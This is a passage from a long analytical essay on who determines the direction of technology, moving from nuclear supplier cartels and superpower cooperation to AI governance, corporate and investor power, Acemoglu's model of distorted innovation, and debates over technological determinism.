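That sale took place two years after the cartel adopted its guidelines, so the cartel clearly did not block every sale. Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December 1989, and the country soon turned to purely civilian nuclear power. Gheorghe attributes the change to American dominance after the Cold War, which left Romania unable to find suppliers. But the result would have been much the same if the new government had simply no longer wanted a bomb.

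The cases also suggest that great powers affect which designs spread. The Soviet offer to Romania would have made Romania depend on Soviet fuel, and American reactors made South Korea depend on American enriched uranium. A rival British bid offered South Korea reactors that ran on natural uranium, which would have left the country freer to pursue a weapon. The American bid won with the help of bank finance and political pressure. The cartel later blocked enrichment and reprocessing plants but allowed reactors, so many countries can generate nuclear power but few can make their own fuel.

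### How two enemies came to enforce the same rule

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use game theory to explain why the superpowers cooperated. Some scholars describe the NPT as a grand bargain that most states accepted because it suited them, and others as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that the regime depends on both voluntary compliance and coercion. Most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one in which they and all their neighbours have the bomb, so they comply voluntarily as long as they expect others to. A few want the bomb regardless, and if nobody stops them, the rest lose their reason to comply. The superpowers can coerce those few only because most states comply voluntarily.

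Suppose that twenty states could build a nuclear bomb, that three want one whatever happens, and that each of two superpowers gains 20 from a world with no new nuclear states. Coercing a state means a loss of 5, which the superpowers split if they act together. If the other seventeen states comply voluntarily, the superpowers lose 15 in total, or 7.5 each, and both come out well ahead. If all twenty need coercion, the loss is 100, or 50 each, and neither superpower will act. If one superpower coerces the three states alone, it bears the full loss of 15, and it might lose another 10 if its rival wins over the allies it has antagonised, for a total loss of 25 against a gain of 20. Acting together lets the superpowers share the losses and stops either from exploiting the other's efforts.

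Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers did not push for a treaty in the 1950s because each at first saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb, and that each changed its mind after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became much harder to deal with. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in a collection of reviews, Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He thinks that Moscow's main worry was always West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other and both needed to stabilise Europe. If he is right, non-proliferation was partly a by-product of better relations, which are much harder to bring about deliberately than an agreement about exports.

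Enforcement was also selective. Nuti notes that Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. The United States objected to Pakistan's programme until it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington would "set that aside for the time being", according to another reviewer in the forum. Pakistan went on to build the bomb. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless find that the arrangement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. They base this on data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

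### How much ten cases can show

Gheorghe counts seven new nuclear-armed states in 1945–74, two in 1975–90, and one gained and one lost in 1991–2014. Based on the dates in Sechser's *Sharing the Bomb*, the first seven were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India, and the next two were South Africa and Pakistan. In the last period, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up.

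These counts fit Gheorghe's predictions, but there are only ten cases. If countries had acquired the bomb at a constant rate over those 70 years, there would be about an 8% chance that at least seven of the ten did so in the first 30. For the Cold War alone, the same calculation gives about a one-in-three chance, so the apparent slowdown after 1974 could easily be luck. She also leaves the United States and Britain off her list of countries whose weapons programmes the market helped. Without those two, a new nuclear state appeared about every six years in the first period and every eight years in the second.

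Her evidence on trade is stronger because there is much more of it. She identified the supplier of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and found that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants collapsed after the cartel formed. In the late 1970s, twelve countries were hedgers or were trying to become hedgers or nuclear powers. By 2014, Saudi Arabia was the only one still trying to become a hedger.

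Perhaps few countries wanted the bomb. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises the case that states join the NPT because they already have no intention of building weapons, so the treaty does not constrain them. Coe and Vaynman can accept most of this, because their model requires most states to comply voluntarily. They would add that these states remain willing to comply only while they trust the great powers to stop the others. In her 2026 book *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe counts more than thirty states that have sought the bomb, so lack of interest cannot be the whole explanation, though states counted as seeking it may have made very different degrees of effort. The book extends her theory to China and Israel, which took advantage of the early competition among suppliers, and to Brazil and Iraq, which suppliers jointly refused.

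Another objection is that a determined country can build the technology it is unable to buy. R. Scott Kemp, whose work Gheorghe cites, has questioned how much export controls can limit the spread of gas centrifuges. She replies that every nuclear-armed state used more than one route, and that the market contributed to eight of the ten programmes. But a programme can count among the eight even if the market mattered little to it. The Soviet Union is included, although it relied mainly on its own industry, captured German facilities and spies, and would almost certainly have built a bomb without buying anything.

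It is also unclear how often civilian technology leads to weapons. Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator, warned in the 1970s that nuclear energy programmes offered the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route" to the bomb. Miller (2022) takes the opposite view in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Gheorghe's theory does not require Gilinsky to be right, because she accepts that most countries with nuclear technology never try to build a weapon.

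The political scientist Bryan Early (2020) suggests two simpler explanations for the decline. Treaties and export rules may have accumulated and grown stronger over the decades regardless of the distribution of power, and suppliers may have learned from experience, above all from India's test, which technologies were too dangerous to sell. Gheorghe could answer that the superpowers created many of those rules, but the dates are harder for her to explain. The superpowers founded the IAEA in 1957 and concluded the NPT in 1968, both in what she classes as a period of intense rivalry. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, whom she quotes, says that East–West conflict never threatened the effectiveness of the Suppliers Group. That conflict was severe in the early 1980s. States may therefore need rivalry to ease before they can create a cartel, but need much less goodwill to maintain it.

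The explanations predict different outcomes if the great powers fall out again. Gheorghe expects that the cartel would then weaken and nuclear weapons would spread. If suppliers are cautious because they learned from experience, however, they should stay cautious. Writing in 2020, Early thought that the next ten to twenty years could show which explanation is right.

The cartel seems to be weakening. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russia and China went from supporting pressure on Iran and North Korea to obstructing it. The United States also damaged cooperation by leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* (Brennan, 2025) finds that the United States is losing its dominance of nuclear exports and, with it, its influence over the rules. Washington has asked buyers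 of American reactors to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, but Saudi Arabia, which wants enrichment technology, can turn to other countries that may ask for less. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), nuclear cooperation could still make the United States safer, but the near-term prospects are dim. But no eleventh country has acquired the bomb yet, so the central part of Gheorghe's forecast remains untested.

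### What the theory predicts for AI

Gheorghe writes only about nuclear technology, but her three groups have rough equivalents in AI. The suppliers are the countries whose companies make chips, run data centres and develop models. The buyers are countries that cannot do these things themselves, and the only plausible thwarters are the United States and China. Because those two are intense rivals, her theory predicts weak regulation and rapid spread. If other great powers emerge, regulation should be weaker still. Governments in the Gulf or South-East Asia should be able to get better terms from each side by talking to the other, as Bhabha did.

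The theory fits AI models better than chips. A Chinese company that releases an open-weight model charges nothing for the download and has little control over what people do with it, so rivals will find its terms hard to beat. But Gheorghe notes that buyers lose bargaining power when there is only one seller. The nuclear market has hardly ever had a single seller, whereas TSMC is close to being the only seller of advanced chips. The United States can therefore restrict chips without China's agreement, as it already does through export controls. Like Horowitz's argument about the cost of imitation, the theory implies that the ability to use AI will spread faster than the ability to train frontier models.

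Coe and Vaynman's model gives little reason to expect joint control of AI in general. In the model, the superpowers could coerce the countries that wanted nuclear weapons because most countries were content without them, whereas hardly any government is content without AI. Joint control is more plausible for a narrow set of dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. But even there, it would be much harder to separate dangerous uses from acceptable ones than it was with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could ban sales of reprocessing plants and still sell reactors because they are separate installations, while the same AI model may be able to help with both vaccines and weapons.

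Their history also suggests that cooperation would come late. The superpowers changed course only after France and China had the bomb, and they set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group only after India's test. A comparable shock from a third country's AI, or from a terrorist group's, might lead the United States and China to cooperate. By then the relevant model weights might already be on thousands of computers, and a cartel could not recall them.

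Several writers want the two governments to act before that happens. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the United States and China, as the only AI superpowers, had little time to agree on limits to the most dangerous uses. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in 2025, want states to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, much as they restrict access to fissile material. Both proposals depend on the great powers having a common interest in keeping the technology from others, and that interest is so far weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. A superpower has less to fear from supplying a small country with a good language model, because the model would not let that country deter it as a nuclear weapon would, and the superpower may gain an ally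 or a customer.

Gheorghe treats each exporting country as a single actor because nuclear companies need their government's approval to export. This assumption fits AI poorly, because AI companies have mostly decided for themselves which models to release and to whom. To form a cartel, the US and Chinese governments would each need much firmer control over their own companies.

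## The view that firms and investors decide

Private companies have paid for nearly all of today's frontier AI models, and they decide which ones to build. The argument that these companies and their investors set the direction of AI rests on how much others depend on them. A team with a new idea for an AI system needs money, chips and customers. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and some of them also sell cloud services, invest in start-ups and develop their own models. An alternative to their approach can fail simply because nobody with enough money and chips tries it at full scale. On this view, states may compete for AI or restrict its spread, but a few companies design the technology for their own customers.

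### Structural power

In her 1988 book *States and Markets*, the British scholar Susan Strange distinguished two kinds of power. Relational power is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Structural power is the ability to set the conditions under which others must act, or "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). Strange thought structural power came from control over security, production, credit and knowledge, and she did not assume that governments held it. Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, emphasise that in her account states, companies and other actors generate power together, so researchers have to find out who holds it in each case.

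In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) applies the idea to AI by describing a chain in which finance pays for infrastructure and infrastructure limits which capabilities anyone can develop. Those capabilities may or may not make the economy more productive, and expectations about productivity then determine who gets the next round of finance.

A team that wants to try an alternative to the large language model first needs investors, who will compare it with companies that already have products and revenue. If they expect language models to win, they will offer the team less money or ask it to build a language model instead. The team then needs chips, which it will probably have to rent from a company that develops competing models. Marciniak (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social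 Transformation* that such a company can reserve scarce processors for itself, give cloud credits to developers it likes, and build its own model into software that millions of people already use.

The team also needs to know how the best existing systems work. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how large their leading models are or how much data they trained them on. The team has had fewer options at each step, although nobody has forbidden it anything.

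Strange's framework is more useful for locating power than for measuring it. The political scientist Carla Norrlöf, whose criticisms Haggart and Germain discuss, objects that the framework lacks clear benchmarks and does not explain how power in one area becomes power in another. Herrera's chain is also conceptual, and he does not test it on data.

Some evidence counts against this view. Marciniak points out that smaller models, open-weight releases, rented compute and the falling cost of running a model make it easier for newcomers to compete. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo does about as well as Grok 4 on several tests because its developers selected their training data carefully. But OLMo is another large language model, so its success suggests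 that a small organisation can build a cheaper version of the dominant design, which is easier than replacing that design.

### From universities to companies

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI. Universities produced one on their own and worked with companies on five more. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. In 2023, industry's share was about 60%. Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, choosing those that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or have historical significance, so it may omit useful but modest university models. That could exaggerate industry's share but would not explain such a large lead.

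The models that took the most compute to train also come from industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In an earlier study that Marciniak summarises, Ahmed and Wahed analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that as deep learning spread, large technology companies and elite universities gained ground on lower-ranked universities, partly because those universities could not afford the computing power.

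Universities still wrote 68.1% of the AI papers published in 2024 whose authors' affiliations Stanford HAI could identify, while industry wrote 11.5%. Academics propose many ideas, but companies decide which ones to test at the largest scale. Marciniak worries that academics who depend on company models or cloud credits will choose questions that suit company infrastructure, and neglect independent safety testing and the replication of earlier results. This is plausible, but the counts of papers and models do not show that better-funded universities would have built a different kind of AI.

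### What investors pay for

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Stanford HAI. American companies received $285.9 billion of this, which is more than 80 times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, though this comparison is as rough as the one for 2024. A few investors made the largest decisions. Only 28 of the year's 5,505 deals exceeded $1 billion, and a single $40 billion round for OpenAI accounted for about 12% of the world total.

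In China the state is a major investor in AI, so if investors do decide the technology's direction, the government is partly deciding it there. Chinese AI companies attracted only $12.4 billion in private investment in 2025. But between 2000 and 2023, government guidance funds, which seek both a financial return and progress towards official goals, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies. That is more than the $131.8 billion those companies raised privately between 2013 and 2025. In March 2025 China announced another state fund, worth $138 billion, for AI and other advanced technologies.

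Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, and the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The offering was roughly 25 times the US government's non-defence AI research budget for 2025. To earn 5% a year on the first-day valuation, Anthropic would need annual profits of almost $90 billion. A company that sold specialised tools to one profession could hardly make that much. Shareholders who pay this price are betting that general-purpose models will do, or help with, a large share of the world's paid work.

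Herrera warns that companies may push automation harder to justify what investors have already spent. Investors can also be wrong. During the internet boom, American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. Many failed, but Marciniak notes that their fibre-optic cables became part of the later internet. A mistaken AI boom would probably leave less behind, because AI chips become obsolete much faster than cables.

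### When profit favours the wrong technology

In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the most profitable direction for technology can differ from the one that would benefit society most. His argument assumes only that researchers work on whatever pays best. It does not require anyone to have the power to set the conditions for everyone else, which Strange examined in *States and Markets*.

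His model has two competing technologies, such as automation that replaces workers and tools that make workers more productive. Three things determine how much research goes into each. A larger market or a higher markup, the margin between price and cost, makes a technology more profitable to develop. As a technology advances, what it produces becomes cheaper, so further improvements earn less. But past advances also make the next ones easier. Research settles where both technologies are equally profitable to develop.

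Let n be the amount of progress in automation for each unit of progress in tools for workers. If markups are equal and only automation harms third parties, the model gives

n(best for society) ÷ n(market) = (1 − τ)^(σ ÷ (1 − δσ))

Here τ is the harm that developers of automation ignore, σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one kind of input for the other, and δ measures how much past progress in a technology helps its future progress.

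Acemoglu estimates τ from the earnings of people who lose their jobs. An employer who replaces a worker with a machine saves the whole wage but does not bear the worker's loss, which is about 15% of later earnings. Combined with estimates of how many jobs robots eliminate, this gives τ = 0.07. Patent data from 66 countries give σ = 1.69 and δ = 0.23. The exponent, σ ÷ (1 − δσ), is then 1.69 ÷ (1 − 0.39), or about 2.77, and 0.93 to the power of 2.77 is 0.82. If the market produces 100 units of progress in automation for every 100 in tools for workers, society would do best with 82 in automation. If past progress gave no advantage (δ = 0), the best figure would be 88, so early leads account for a good part of the distortion. If δσ exceeded 1, nearly all research would end up in one technology, which is a form of lock-in.

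The resulting loss is modest, at about 1% of consumption, and the estimates are uncertain. If only half of workers lose earnings, the best figure rises from 82 to 91. Other analyses of the data bring it as low as 34. The patents date from 1986 to 2015 and cover industrial automation, so none of these numbers measures a distortion in AI. In health care, where Acemoglu finds much higher markups on cures than on prevention, the best ratio of cures to prevention is less than half the market ratio.

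Market size has a well-documented effect on which treatments are developed. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that a 1% larger market for a type of drug led to about 4% more new drugs of that type. Other research that Acemoglu cites shows that medical researchers worldwide respond to diseases in rich countries but not in poor ones. Patients in poor countries may need treatment just as badly but cannot pay for it.

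Developers' beliefs also affect which technologies they build. Acemoglu suspects that dominant companies, and research traditions dating from the 1950s and 1960s, have led AI developers to value matching human performance over helping people work. He does not estimate the effect, but in his model, if everyone overestimated the productivity of automation research by 10%, the ratio of automation to tools for workers would be about 30% too high, because 1.1 to the power of 2.77 is 1.3. In a market with many independent investors, someone who noticed the mistake could profit by funding the neglected technology. That correction is less likely when a few companies with similar beliefs control most of the money and chips.

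With AI, automation is harder to separate from tools that help workers than it is in factories. An industrial robot replaces particular workers, while a company can use the same language model to replace its staff or to help them. Marciniak cites a study of 5,172 customer support agents who resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, with the largest gains among the least experienced. The employer could have used those gains to raise pay, serve more customers or cut jobs. For general-purpose models, much of the choice that concerns Acemoglu therefore comes after development, when employers decide how to use them.

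### When governments use companies' networks

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have shown how a network that companies build for profit can become an instrument of the state, which they call "weaponized interdependence". International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to join where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut other countries off. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used records from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, to track terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

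Governments can restrict what companies do with their chips and data centres, which is a serious objection to the idea that whoever owns the compute decides. Nvidia designs the chips and would profit from selling more of them in China, but the US government can forbid the sale. A cloud company owns its data centres, but a government can restrict which foreigners it serves. Strange's work does not settle the matter, because her view changed. In 1988 she attributed structural power to the US government together with the companies that depended on it. By 1996, in *The Retreat of the State*, she thought that markets had come to dominate governments on many issues.

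The reply to Farrell and Newman is that a government can exploit a network only while the rest of the world keeps using it, so it depends on its own companies staying dominant. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) draws on their work to argue that states have a reason to rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them. The United States, for example, chose to leave the internet in private hands and exploit its position there rather than work with other countries on regulation.

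This dependence protects a company less if the government has an alternative. The US government could break with one developer of frontier models and buy from another, but nobody could quickly replace TSMC. A government that needs a strong AI industry may therefore be lenient towards the industry as a whole but harsh towards a single company.

Weaponized interdependence also affects how AI spreads more directly than how it is designed. By the time a government takes control of a hub, companies have usually decided what kind of technology the network carries. State orders to AI companies, and the companies' lobbying in response, can then alter the balance of influence between them.

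### Do competing firms choose anything?

A company determines the direction of AI only if another company would have acted differently in its place. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Other contractors continued the work, and Palantir now supplies the Maven system that the American military uses in combat. Google's choice seems to have had little effect on whether the technology came into use.

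In Acemoglu's model, each researcher goes where the return is highest, and if one refuses a job, another takes it. No individual choice therefore changes the direction of research, but changes in wages, prices, demand or the law do. During the American Civil War, the Union Navy's blockade cut British mills off from the Southern cotton that their spinning machines were designed for. Inventors turned to machines that could handle Indian cotton, and according to a study by Walker Hanlon that Acemoglu cites, patents for spinning technology surged while those for weaving did not. Textile companies paid for the new machines, but the navy had changed which machines were profitable through a blockade that was not meant to affect spinning.

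Companies have more freedom when nobody yet knows what customers want. Hardly anyone was asking for a general-purpose chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its developers and investors had to guess at demand. Companies may also be free to choose when several options are profitable, and the best example in AI is probably how they provide access to their models. For 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers sold access over the internet and kept the weights private. The next most common approach was to release the weights without restrictions. A company's market position may still limit its choice, since a company with few customers gains more from giving its model away than the market leader would.

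Competition does not guarantee variety either. Acemoglu argues that markets tend to invest too little in alternatives that would become valuable only if conditions changed, because each company does better by pursuing whatever looks best today. Ten companies competing to build the best large language model may lower prices and speed up progress without developing a different kind of AI.

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have different owners and main businesses, and Alibaba answers to a different government. Yet all three have put large language models at the centre of their AI work, so the preferences of any one company's owners cannot explain why this design prevailed. The three may have been following the same demand or copying the same early success, but they may also have had no other design available that worked as well.

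## The view that the technology sets its own course

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba may all have built large language models because nothing else worked as well. If so, the technology has shaped the path of AI more than the companies and governments behind it have. Historians call this idea technological determinism. Its moderate form holds that the laws of nature and existing knowledge determine the main inventions, while power affects mostly their timing and details.

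Mechanize, a company dedicated to "the full automation of the economy", holds a stronger version of this view. In the blog post *The future of AI is already written*, it compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley and concludes that attempts to steer technology only delay the result. The supposed choices it discusses include the one Acemoglu modelled, between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that developers can still decide which technologies to advance first. Mechanize has an obvious commercial interest in the belief that nobody can stop automation, but its evidence is worth considering. It points out that separate inventors often make the same invention, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish both developed intensive farming, bureaucratic states and monumental buildings after 10,000 years apart.

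### The same invention, twice

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, infers in *Convergence* (2010) that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. Different people have often come up with the same invention. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with a rival design. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected nearly 150 such cases and suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

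A list of multiple inventions cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, therefore took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a list that Wikipedia's editors had drawn up for another purpose. He found that for 105 of them (55%), more than one person had described a plausible version, seriously tried to build it, or built it. For 72 (38%), more than one person succeeded or came close. Both shares are large, but well below what Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, which is that independent teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

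Potter's count also depends on whether inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock, for example, seems to have started work on vulcanised rubber only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Where historians described two efforts as independent, Potter generally accepted their judgement.

Ordinary discoveries have far fewer duplicates. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% reported that they had already been beaten to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before they publish, usually in confidence, so the deposits show when two teams independently worked on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. At the US patent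 office, disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of patents.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long the world would wait for a discovery if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 2% a year it is 67%, so a typical abandoned idea would probably stay undiscovered for two decades. At 10% a year it falls to 12%. Important ideas are likely to have the higher rate because they attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that human knowledge is robust to individual discoverers giving up in its main areas but not in its finer details.

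He thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, because his list includes such inventions and the overall rate of duplication is still high, though he calls this weak evidence.

Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but this is not enough to establish determinism. If Bell had died young, Gray would have invented the telephone. But both men lived in the United States, and both came to the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, a problem telegraph companies would have paid to solve. Their example does not show what inventors would have made in a country with no telegraph industry.

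### When scientists could not read each other's work

A better test is to compare researchers who work apart, which wars have made possible a few times. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to enemy scientists fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, whose research Clancy summarises, compared the titles of papers from the two sides. The papers' topics grew less alike every year until the war ended. The gap then stopped growing, but the two sides did not fully converge again. Some of the divergence may have come from wartime governments' research priorities rather than lost contact, but that would also be an effect of power on research.

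The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for longer. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Around 1990 he asked a Soviet mathematician and found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. But the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not dramatically change how many papers Americans published or how often others cited them. Perhaps the Americans had already found the most important results themselves, or perhaps those results had crossed the Iron Curtain earlier.

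In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that path dependence, the lasting influence of early events on later ones, is probably strong but has limits. Inventors mostly combine things that already exist, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly, from about a million with 20 components to about a billion with 30. People try these combinations haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. But most combinations are useless, so the number of useful ones may be small. The regularities of nature are also the same wherever researchers start, and inventors can look ahead in a way that biological evolution cannot. Clancy suspects that policy can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms turn up eventually.

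This is probably the best summary of the evidence, but "eventually" may mean a long time, and "details" is a broad term. It includes whether a company releases its model's weights, which determines who can use the technology.

### Societies that took other paths

Civilisations that developed without contact provide the longest-running test of whether technology sets its own course, and Mechanize argues that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed in similar ways. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas thinks that many others developed differently, and gives examples in *No True Scotland* (2026), part of a series on technological contingency. Cahokia, a large settlement near modern St Louis, had a complex hierarchy but no writing. Pacific islanders navigated with charts made of sticks. Subsistence farmers in Neolithic Britain built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in volume to the pyramids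 of Giza. Maas concludes that the workable paths are limited but more numerous than people usually assume.

A determinist can reply that such societies were not technological civilisations. Maas considers five ways to draw that line and rejects them all. If civilisations are defined as societies with monuments, roads and standing armies, it is circular to claim that every civilisation developed them. Enduring art is a poor criterion because survival depends on the material. The Kushan empire built wooden towers hundreds of feet high in what is now Peshawar, and lightning burned them down. A test based on human welfare would exclude oppressive empires, whose technology plainly matters, and one based on resilience would exclude the many states that fell to neighbours with simpler tools.

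The fifth criterion would count only the societies that led towards the industrial revolution. Maas finds this criterion the most interesting, but historians disagree about what made that revolution possible. If it was cheap coal, the relevant choices were about mining, but if it was the spread of ideas, the printing press mattered most. Until historians agree, nobody can tell which earlier lines of development did not lead to it. Maas proposes to include all these societies as evidence and then decide how much each should count.

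Maas is right that excluding the awkward cases in advance begs the question. It is harder to say how much those cases should count, and he accepts that we can learn more about modern technology from recent societies than from remote ones. He quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought technical change followed a more predictable path under capitalism because an "economic force field" guided it. AI companies are under that economic pressure and can copy one another within months. An approach can work well in isolation and still not survive competition, as Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism would predict. But in that case rivalry and markets narrow the options, and the technology has not set its own course.

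### Why the effects arrive late

A technology can also constrain people after its invention, by being slow and difficult to use well. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe apply this idea to general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. These technologies keep improving, have many different uses across many industries, and deliver their full benefits only in combination with other inventions. Screws do not qualify because people use them everywhere but only to fasten things.

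The electrification of factories shows why the benefits take so long to arrive. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which required a different factory layout and workers with new skills. Manufacturers could buy dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on their productivity until the 1920s.

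Ding and Dafoe find that armies and navies had a similar experience with electricity, which improved searchlights, gunnery, communications and codebreaking, and helped factories mass-produce weapons. Hardly anyone foresaw this. Popular writers expected electric death rays, and Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did most to electrify his service, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to do so fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

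The benefits went mainly to countries whose civilian economies already had the skills. Before the First World War, the Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and tried to create a domestic industry. Russia still had no leading electrical company and imported essential parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, the Germans read its marching orders, and about 100,000 Russians were taken prisoner. Russia's submarines, though, were close to Britain's in quality, which Ding and Dafoe take as evidence that general backwardness does not explain the failure with electricity. The comparison is imperfect because Russian submarines relied on German engines, and the evidence comes from one technology and two countries. Still, it suggests that a government cannot develop a general-purpose technology for its army alone.

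On this account, downloading an open-weight model is like buying a dynamo. Some scholars expect AI to narrow the gaps between armies because companies develop it and sell it widely. Ding and Dafoe expect the advantage to go to armies that can draw on many competent AI engineers rather than a few star researchers. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding extends this argument to whole economies, saying that a country gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology widely, even if another country pioneered it. A seven-month lead in models would then matter less than how many hospitals, factories and ministries use them well. The argument would fail if, as the dominance doctrine holds, a short lead could keep growing.

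In 2021 Ding and Dafoe guessed that, if AI followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. That now looks late, because an office can install new software without being rebuilt, and because they cite evidence that the wait for gains from new general-purpose technologies has been getting shorter. The American military already uses AI in combat, but this alone does not refute their estimate, since navies used radio in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, long before electricity had its full effect.

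Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, employers, regulators and professional bodies can speed up or slow down the use of AI even if they have no influence on its design. The position would be hard to defend if AI became able to take over whole jobs with little reorganisation of the work around it.

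The order in which AI gains abilities probably depends more on the technology itself. A developer can train a model on mathematics or programming by having a computer check millions of attempts, but no such check exists for a business strategy or a peace plan. American and Chinese developers face this constraint equally, whoever funds them.

### Predictions that help to come true

People who call advanced AI inevitable usually extrapolate from a pattern they see in history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI that matches or surpasses people across many tasks to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. They argue that the camps disagree mainly about three questions that no experiment settles: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technology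 as a whole is speeding up.

Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis have long disagreed about the course of technological progress. Kurzweil, an inventor, believes that it is exponential, while Modis, a forecaster, believes that it follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at some limit. For the standard S-curve, the growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where r is the initial rate, x is the level so far and K is the limit. When x is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than on an exponential curve, which is too small a difference to detect in real data. Early data can therefore fit both views. A wrong estimate of K can also make the forecast wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

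Fisher and Severini somewhat understate how much technical evidence can settle. They wrote in January 2025, when it was still reasonable to doubt that systems trained on human work could surpass human experts. AI has since surpassed experts on some hard problems, which is technical evidence rather than an interpretation of history. This evidence does not settle how AI will affect society, or when.

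More importantly, they argue that belief in inevitability reinforces itself. A government or company that is sure somebody will build advanced AI has a strong reason to build it first. If such AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. That outcome would look like determinism, but it would rest on expectations, which people can revise.

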